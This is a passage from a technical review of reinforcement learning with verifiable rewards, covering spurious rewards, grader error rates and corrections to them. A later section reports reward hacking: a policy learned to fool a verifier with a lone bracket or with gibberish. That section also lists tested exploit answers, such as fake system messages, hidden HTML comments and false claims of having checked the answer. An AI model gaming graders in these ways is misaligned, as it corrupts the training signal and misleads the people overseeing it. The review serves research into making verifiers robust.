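To choose the wrong answers, the researchers labeled each problem with the model's most frequent answer and trained only on problems where that label was wrong. Such answers may be close to the correct ones, so the reward could still have reinforced mostly sound reasoning. This cannot explain the coin-flip result, because that reward does not depend on the response at all. The coin flip worked at reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as the mathematics predicts.

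The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Wrong-answer and format rewards also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models improved little under spurious rewards, and some got worse. OLMo improved significantly only with correct answers.

Much of the difference comes from the models' tendency to write Python code in their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo already fine-tuned on worked examples, wrote code in 98% of responses, but it was right less often with code (21%) than without (40%).

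Shao and colleagues then manipulated the model's use of Python directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. When they gave the format reward only to boxed responses without Python, the reward no longer improved the score, so boxing the answer probably contributed little to the format reward's 13.8-point gain. However, rewarding wrong answers still produced the full MATH-500 gain under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Less repetition in the responses is another possible explanation.

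### Why random rewards raised the score

GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so a coin-flip reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so correct answers gain no advantage on average. Some other part of the training process must therefore reinforce useful behaviour.

Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in June 2025, but their February 2026 revision emphasises clipping, the limit on how far one update can move the policy. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding an increase once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. The largest increase that still earns credit is therefore

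$$\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \le \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a token at 0.001 can rise by only 0.0002. On this account, noise favours what the policy already tends to write, such as Python code. When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, the steady gains disappeared. But runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance, so this comparison is less decisive.

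Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping provides a useful learning signal. They derive bounds on its contribution and argue that it cannot directly improve performance. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied, but lower entropy alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the difference between models partly to strength, because random rewards disrupt training less when more of a policy's responses are already correct. This explanation fits Shao and colleagues' observation that smaller models benefited less.

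Others suspect that the test problems were in the pretraining data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their opening words, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random and wrong-answer rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little benefit or some harm for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It also found that simply removing the chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question, raised the untrained Qwen model's score to about the level reached with the spurious rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into pretraining, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement.

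Memorisation and answer format can both contribute to training gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorised answers on MATH-500 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, where it found no such signs, the gain was small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper suggests this gain may come from format.

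Contamination does not easily explain the less consistent gains in other model families. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it. They attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

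More recent experiments change the prompt as well as the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem. The results differed depending on whether the instruction was included, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour even when the reward carries no information, and that some random updates then reinforce it. The outcome also depends on the starting model, since two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts after training on identical responses and rewards.

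These explanations are largely compatible. Clipping could strengthen a habit, and that habit could be writing code, recalling an answer or following a format. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The disagreement is about why the score rises, and Shao and colleagues themselves now write that gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

### Separating format gains from reasoning gains

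The easiest control is to rescore the stored outputs of both models with a second extractor, which requires no new training. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs. If that rate is low, training may raise the score merely by making answers readable. The second extractor has to find answers equally well in both models' outputs. In a small test with a Llama model, training moved answers away from the places that Lyu's own extractor checks. The score from that extractor fell by 19 points, although the trained model was no less accurate on the answers the extractor could read.

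A fair baseline also requires trying several prompts on the untrained model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues' team, found that a prompt with no relevant content raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random-reward training did. In a 2025 essay on baseline scores in reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared reported results with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

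Control runs can replace the correct-answer reward with a format-only or random one and leave everything else unchanged. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running these controls and testing on several model families. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct-answer reward raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, which was 15.3 more than the format-only reward and 7.7 more than the random reward. Those margins are better estimates of what the correct answers contributed than the full gain, though the effects may not simply add up.

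Finally, the test problems should be newer than the pretraining data. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models Shao and colleagues tested, correct-answer rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer. With correct-answer rewards, the share of responses containing Python first rose, as it did with the other rewards, but then fell as the model became more accurate without code.

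## Correcting training for random grading errors

If a grader's errors are random, one number is enough to predict how much they weaken training, and a formula can partly correct for them. Errors are random in this sense if all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted, regardless of how the policy wrote them, which is only approximately true of real graders.

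### How much of the signal survives

Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate and ρ₋ the false-negative rate. A wrong response earns a reward of 1 with probability ρ₊, and a correct one earns it with probability 1 − ρ₋. If r* is the true reward (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and r̃ is the reward the grader gives, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,r^* = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

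The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, leaving J times the true signal. J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi quote its error rates for MATH-500.

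| Grader | False positives | False negatives | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| LLM judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

The judge preserves only about half of the signal. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which grading errors change. The average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is therefore J/σ, which depends on how hard the problem is for the policy.

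If a quarter of the policy's attempts are correct, as in the subset problem, the gap in a very large group is 2.31 with perfect grading, 2.15 with the rule-based checker and 1.01 with the judge. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, the gaps are 10.1, 9.5 and 1.1. The gap with the judge is 44% of the gap with perfect grading on the easier problem, but only about a tenth on the harder one, where most of the responses the judge accepts are wrong. False negatives, by contrast, shrink the gap most on problems that the policy nearly always solves.

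### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a correct or a wrong response to a problem. If p is the probability of a wrong one and η the learning rate, GRPO changes p at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

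Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines how the policy changes. Wrong responses disappear if J is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative, while at zero the policy drifts without improving. Under the model, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy as perfect grading, provided that the policy sometimes solves the problem at the start. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

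Doubling is only a rule of thumb, because σ changes too. The equations also show that false negatives especially slow the last stretch of training. With false negatives, the error remaining after t steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t rather than 1/t², so removing 90% of it takes ten times as many steps in total instead of about three times.

To test the prediction, Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using rewards with errors added at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with the boundary near zero, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% under clean rewards. This fits the expectation that, because of the division by σ, false positives should do more harm to a policy that fails most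 of its problems. The runs lasted two epochs, too short to show whether the models trained on noisy rewards would eventually catch up.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether extra computation closes the accuracy gap. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with added grading errors and increased the number of solutions per problem, but the gap persisted. This is weak evidence against the theory, because generating more solutions per problem differs from training for more steps, but it counts against the practical advice to make up for a poor grader with more computation.

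*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as GRPO's original form does. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, which further training does not improve. Rad and colleagues' equal endpoint applies to training without the penalty.

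*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined grading errors that were not deliberately planted, by following policies trained on programming tests that accept some wrong programs. J was well above zero and, as the theory predicts, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Training can therefore reinforce mistakes on individual problems even when the grading errors are harmless on average.

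### Two corrections to the gradient

Cai and colleagues derive two ways to correct an update for known error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

For the LLM judge in the table, the corrected reward is 1.32 for an acceptance and −0.67 for a rejection. A correct response, which the judge accepts 83.8% of the time, then earns 1 on average, and a wrong response earns 0 on average. The correction fixes only these averages, so individual verdicts are as unreliable as before. It also makes updates noisier, because dividing by J multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J², which is about 4 for this judge and 100 for a grader with a J of 0.1.

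The backward correction needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, because it aims for the right direction and lets the size of the update vary. Giving accepted responses a weight of ρ₋ and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ₋) achieves this:

1. A correct response has an average weight of (1 − ρ₋)ρ₋ − ρ₋(1 − ρ₋), which is zero.
2. A wrong response has an average weight of ρ₊ρ₋ − (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋), which simplifies to −J.
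3. The average update therefore makes wrong responses less likely. Since all the probabilities add up to one, correct responses become more likely.

In the forward version, the false-positive rate affects only the size of the step. The method doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay small even for a poor grader. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the forward version converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

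Gupta and Joshi point out that either correction has to come after GRPO normalises the rewards. Normalisation removes any shift or rescaling that applies to the whole group, so it would cancel a correction made earlier.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 448 of 1,000 responses and never accepts a wrong one. The small model rechecks 55 of the 552 rejections and finds 5 correct answers, which suggests about 50 among all the rejections. The estimated rate is 50/(448 + 50), or 10%. This estimate depends on the small model's accuracy. If that model also accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw, the estimate would rise to about 14%.

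Whereas TinyV overturns individual rejections, the forward correction uses a sample of them to estimate a rate and then reweights every response.

With injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. This is encouraging because such errors are not strictly random. With real graders, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points, about the same as TinyV's gain on other benchmarks. Uncorrected noise could also damage abilities outside mathematics. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

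### Measuring the error rates before training

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula as the backward correction, but they change GRPO's divisor so that normalisation does not cancel the correction. They subtract the variance added by grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards, then divide by the square root of the result, which estimates the standard deviation under perfect grading. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so correcting the rewards is enough.

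With artificial false-positive and false-negative rates of 30% and 40%, respectively, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% it reached with clean rewards. At milder rates of 10% and 20%, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% on GSM8K with corrected rewards, compared with 65.7% with clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a form of regularisation. But at best it restores the clean update on average, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain Llama's higher score.

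They then replaced the artificial errors with real reward models, whose scores they converted to accept-or-reject decisions. To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K's training examples and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. They calculated the J values below by counting each reward model's mistakes on these examples. The accuracies are for training with Dr. GRPO.

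| Policy | Reward model | J | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

All four results improved, by up to 6.7 points. But AceMath, which has the higher J, trained the worse policy each time, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be because correct answers with altered numbers don't represent a policy's actual mistakes well, so the measured rates may not apply during training.

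El Mansouri and colleagues use the same pair of error rates for every problem, so in Dr. GRPO their correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it cannot single out wrongly accepted answers. Weakening the penalty might produce much of the same gain.

A comparison under ordinary GRPO suggests how much these scores vary by chance. One set of runs corrected the rewards but kept the usual division by their standard deviation. By the paper's own algebra, this leaves every advantage unchanged, yet accuracy with the Llama reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Chance is a better explanation, since the two methods are mathematically identical, but the paper takes the drop as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. The 3.7-point drop is larger than the 2.7-point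 gain from the full correction with the same reward model.

### Experiments that found little harm

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every correct solution to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, which gives a J of 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Training failed when 50% were reversed, where J is zero.

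That result is weaker evidence of tolerance to noise than it looks, because the same model reached 70.2% when the reward counted phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Most of the improvement therefore did not require information about correctness, much as with the spurious rewards that Shao and colleagues tested. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

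Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test in programming, with Qwen3 8B and GRPO. They reversed the test results for whole groups of solutions, redrawing the errors each time a problem came up. Average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without added errors at error rates up to 20%, and fell 2.0 points short at 30%. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change in score at the 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

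Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times its value without grading errors, and 1 − 2q equals J when both error rates are q. If every solution in a group is wrong, the group produces no update whether or not its rewards are reversed.

If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the grader has an independent 10% chance of misgrading each one, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that solution receives an advantage of +2.65. Plesner and colleagues found that such errors did more harm than reversing the grades of whole groups. Lv and colleagues had expected them to do less, because they would only make rewards sparser. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 86.4% when individual grades were reversed and 89.1% when whole groups were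 reversed, compared with 90.0% without errors. The runs with individual errors used only two random seeds, but GLM4 9B showed the same pattern.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a different kind of error, in which the grader works but the reference answers are wrong. They started with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had used as labels, and found that at least 16.4% were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed a match. They removed these using GPT-5 Pro, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

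Trained entirely on these labels, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with clean training, and no higher than it did with a reward for boxing the answer. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the difference between training on correct and wrong labels had been only 5.0 points. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less damage. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average score across the benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean training.

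Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not help in Zhu and Kang's tests, even with the true noise rates. When half of the labels were artificially made wrong, it and four other GRPO variants all scored at least 3 points below training on clean labels. Real errors also hurt training on translating questions into database queries, where Zhu and Kang had to correct 62% of a sample of 600 training examples. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals, and forward correction again gave no consistent benefit.

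Calculating J separately for each problem shows why. Suppose the stored answer to the subset problem were 524287. The checker would reject both correct solutions and accept one of the six wrong ones. The false-negative rate would be 1 and the false-positive rate 1/6, so J would be 1 − 1 − 1/6, or −0.17. If the stored answer were instead the policy's most common wrong answer, and four of the six wrong solutions matched it, J would be −0.67.

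Suppose half of the labels are wrong, with a J of −0.5 each, and the other half are perfect. A correction based on average rates treats all problems alike, so it reinforces the mistake on every mislabelled problem as well as correct answers on the rest, even though the average J of 0.25 looks like a weak but useful signal. A checker that rejects every answer to a problem does less harm, because J for that problem is zero rather than negative.

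Random reversals also make J negative on the affected questions, but they do not consistently reward the same wrong answer. Lv and colleagues rewarded all wrong answers equally on reversed questions, and Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a question came up. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time, and if the label came from the policy, the policy already tends to give that answer. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, and its responses became less varied. They call this a "confirmation bias loop".

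*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a label influences training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, although this point suggests that such labels should be nearly harmless. Rare accidental matches may be responsible, because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone accepted response.

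The two sides also disagree less about the size of the damage than their papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, and they called it robust. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half of the labels were wrong, and they called the noise destructive. The figures are not strictly comparable because the models and algorithms differ. The larger losses come from training with no correct labels, which Lv and colleagues never tried.

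### When the policy can cause the error

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Wrong labels break this assumption because they make the chance of an error depend on the problem too. If it also depends on how the response is written, the policy can change the error rates, and rates measured before training no longer apply. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J predicts training outcomes poorly under such errors. Gupta and Joshi know of no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

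Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.85. Suppose it also accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, which the policy at first almost never writes. A wrong response with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a correct response without it earns 0.9 on average. The measured J is still close to 0.85, but training favours the phrase over the correct answer.

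## A fine-tuned verifier fooled by single symbols and gibberish

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such a trigger by itself. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise equivalent answers, which made it more accurate on stored responses, and then used it to grade the policy's answers. Late in training, the policy began answering problems with a single curly bracket, which the grader accepted.

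### A second opinion on rejected answers

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, using 1,024 problems per step and eight solutions per problem. Math-Verify graded every response first. In the hybrid runs, a language model then reviewed the responses Math-Verify had rejected, as TinyV does.

The first reviewer was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specifically trained to grade. Among stored DeepScaleR responses that Math-Verify had rejected, it accepted half of the correct ones, and 70% of the responses it accepted were correct. Adding it to the rules raised the policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. Each average comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

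Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade solutions. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, sampled eight solutions to each from a 32-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o label them. The small model graded these solutions several times, and the roughly 20,000 gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's labels became its training examples.

Across four data sets, the fine-tuned model recovered 62% of rejected correct answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. Combined with Math-Verify on DeepScaleR, it gave 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% for the untuned model. These figures give no sign that one of the two models would ruin a training run.

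### After 450 steps

The run with the fine-tuned grader looked normal for about 450 steps, or 3.7 million graded responses. Then the training reward jumped, but the oracle reward did not rise with it and fell steeply towards the end. Huang and colleagues measured the oracle reward by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed. Even the best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the run with rules alone.

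The policy had found two kinds of answer that the grader accepted, one of which was a single symbol. On the problem 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, whose reference answer is 0.3, the policy answered "{". The grader wrote that this was the set {0.3}, that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, and that the answer was therefore correct. The 0.3 came from the reference answer in the grader's prompt.

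The other kind was a long string of random characters. In the example Huang and colleagues give, the reference answer is 2039191. The grader copied out the string and marked the two as equivalent without comparing them.

In a later test, single symbols fooled this grader 29.5% of the time. On problems that the policy solves less often than that, answering with such a symbol earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. The fine-tuning examples probably did little to prevent this weakness, because they came from a capable model's ordinary solutions, which would rarely end in a stray bracket. The stored test responses came from similar models, so they could not reveal the weakness either.

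The same grader failed on two other training sets. The table also includes general-verifier, another generative grader with 1.5 billion parameters, which a different group fine-tuned on data from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training set | Test | Rules alone | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and Huang et al.'s grader | Reward leaves oracle near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% | Step 450 |
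| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | Step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% | Step 200 |

On the science questions, the policy trained with the hacked grader scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. Huang and colleagues report no hacking with general-verifier, so fine-tuning a generative grader does not always lead to hacking.

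### Thirteen kinds of meaningless answer

Huang and colleagues tested how widespread the weakness was by writing 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answer and pairing each kind with 471 DeepScaleR problems. The answers included symbols, 1,000-character random strings, words such as "Correct", hidden HTML comments, fake system messages, and claims that the answer had already been checked. The table shows the share of these answers that each grader wrongly accepted.

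| Grader | Parameters | Single symbols | Gibberish | Claim of having checked | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1.5B | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (untuned) | 1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
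| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | 7.0% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Huang et al.'s fine-tuned grader | 1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| general-verifier | 1.5B | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify (discriminative) | 0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify (discriminative) | 3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but the improvement was uneven. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct accepted 16.6% of the claims of having checked, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions accepted none, though the 72-billion-parameter version still accepted 10.0% of the fake system messages. A grader with a low average acceptance rate can still be exploited, since a policy needs only one kind of answer that works. The models specialised in mathematics did worse than the general ones at every size that Huang and colleagues tested in both versions,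 which is a problem for anyone choosing a grader by its mathematical ability.

The test did not predict which graders the policy would exploit. The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter grader accepted nearly a quarter of the single symbols, yet its rewards stayed close to the oracle's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit it. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a policy trained from the same starting model exploited the fine-tuned grader, and writing a bracket takes no mathematical skill. The policy may not have written such answers often enough early in training for GRPO to reinforce them.

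The difference may also come from the graders' prompts. In the tests on stored responses, the untuned graders' prompt included an instruction to mark nonsensical answers, such as a random string, as wrong. The fine-tuned grader's prompt lacked this instruction, both in those tests and in the two transcripts from training. If the untuned grader kept its prompt during training, the comparison mixes the effects of fine-tuning and the instruction. A training run with the same prompt for both graders would separate the two effects.

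### Graders that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative graders and give two reasons why they should be harder to fool. First, a generative grader writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Second, a discriminative grader learns only to separate correct answers from wrong ones, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the wording. A generative grader has to learn a much larger range of outputs and can pick up accidental associations.

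The bracket example fits the first explanation well, since the grader's own reasoning led it to read "{" as {0.3}. The gibberish example fits less well, because the grader wrote almost no reasoning that could have misled it. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The xVerify models differ from the other graders in their training data as well as their output, and Huang and colleagues did not train the same model in both output forms on the same examples.

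xVerify held up when it was tested in training. With the 3-billion-parameter version as the verifier, the training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004 at any reported checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, step 550, the training reward was 0.5555 and the oracle reward was 0.5527. The policy's AIME 2024 score was 21.7%, the highest of any run on DeepScaleR, although it had dropped from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400.

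This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one run with one discriminative grader and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The run continued for only about 100 steps past the point where the other grader failed. A stronger policy or a longer run might find something that xVerify wrongly accepts. Restricting a judge's output to two values also does not seem to be enough protection. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a different judge that gave a binary verdict, in which 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses.

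The size of the gap also depends on the oracle, GPT-4o, because an answer that fools both it and the grader adds nothing to the gap. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel out in the average. If xVerify wrongly accepted 2% of responses and wrongly rejected 1.7%, the gap would be only 0.003. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the first problem by training a 4-billion-parameter policy on tasks where a program can determine the true reward of every response. It found that graders that erred toward acceptance lowered the true reward in every repeated run. Its tasks are narrower than open mathematics, however, and GPT-4o remains a reasonable choice where no exact program exists.

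Evidence from another kind of task weakens the case against generative graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts. When it was the grader, rewards rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B, a generative reasoning model, agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, and its rewards closely tracked the panel's. A strong model that reasons before giving a verdict can be a sound grader, at least for the length of those runs.

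### What accuracy on stored responses predicts

In the rubric experiment, the more accurate grader was also the one that resisted exploitation. Huang and colleagues found no such pattern among their small graders. On the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, general-verifier recovered 86% of the correct answers and the untuned model 49%, yet the policies trained with them averaged 57.0% and 57.3%, respectively. The fine-tuned grader's accuracy was between those two, but the policy trained with it was the worst of the three.

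Gupta and Joshi find a similar mismatch in other work. xVerify's developers found that it classified responses far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy is still informative at the extremes. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than before training, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it.

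The two kinds of result are compatible. Accuracy on ordinary responses determines how well the policy learns while it keeps writing them, but it is almost no guide to how the verifier grades answers missing from the test set. The policy eventually finds such answers if they earn reward. A developer needs both measurements, plus an oracle reward during training, because the test with 13 kinds of answer also failed to predict which graders would be exploited.

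### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A more radical remedy is to remove the grader. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called VeriFree, which discards the policy's final answer and uses the policy itself to score the reasoning:

1. The policy writes its reasoning z for a problem x.
2. The training program appends the reference answer y* in place of the policy's own answer.
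3. The policy computes how probable y* is after that reasoning, and this probability is the reward.

$$R(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that, after some reasoning about the subset problem, the policy would write 524288 with a probability of 0.6. An exact-match checker would reward 60% of samples with 1 and the rest with 0, for an average of 0.6. VeriFree uses the probability itself, 0.6, as the reward. The two methods have the same expected reward if only one answer string counts as correct, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates vary less because it doesn't have to sample an answer. VeriFree never grades an answer the policy writes, so writing "{" gets no reward.

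Each update makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also trains the policy to write the reference answer after the reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. For example, if wrong reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the policy gives 6 a low probability, so the weight is small and the update does little to teach the policy to write 6 after an argument for 7. Earlier methods that used a fixed weight would have reinforced that mismatch.

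Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with general-verifier, the model grader that Huang and colleagues tested. The last column is the mean of the six mathematics scores they report.

| Policy | Reward | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | general-verifier | 47.0% | 24.5% | 43.2% |
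| Qwen3-1.7B | VeriFree | 46.9% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | general-verifier | 63.0% | 34.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriFree | 63.5% | 35.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | general-verifier | 65.9% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
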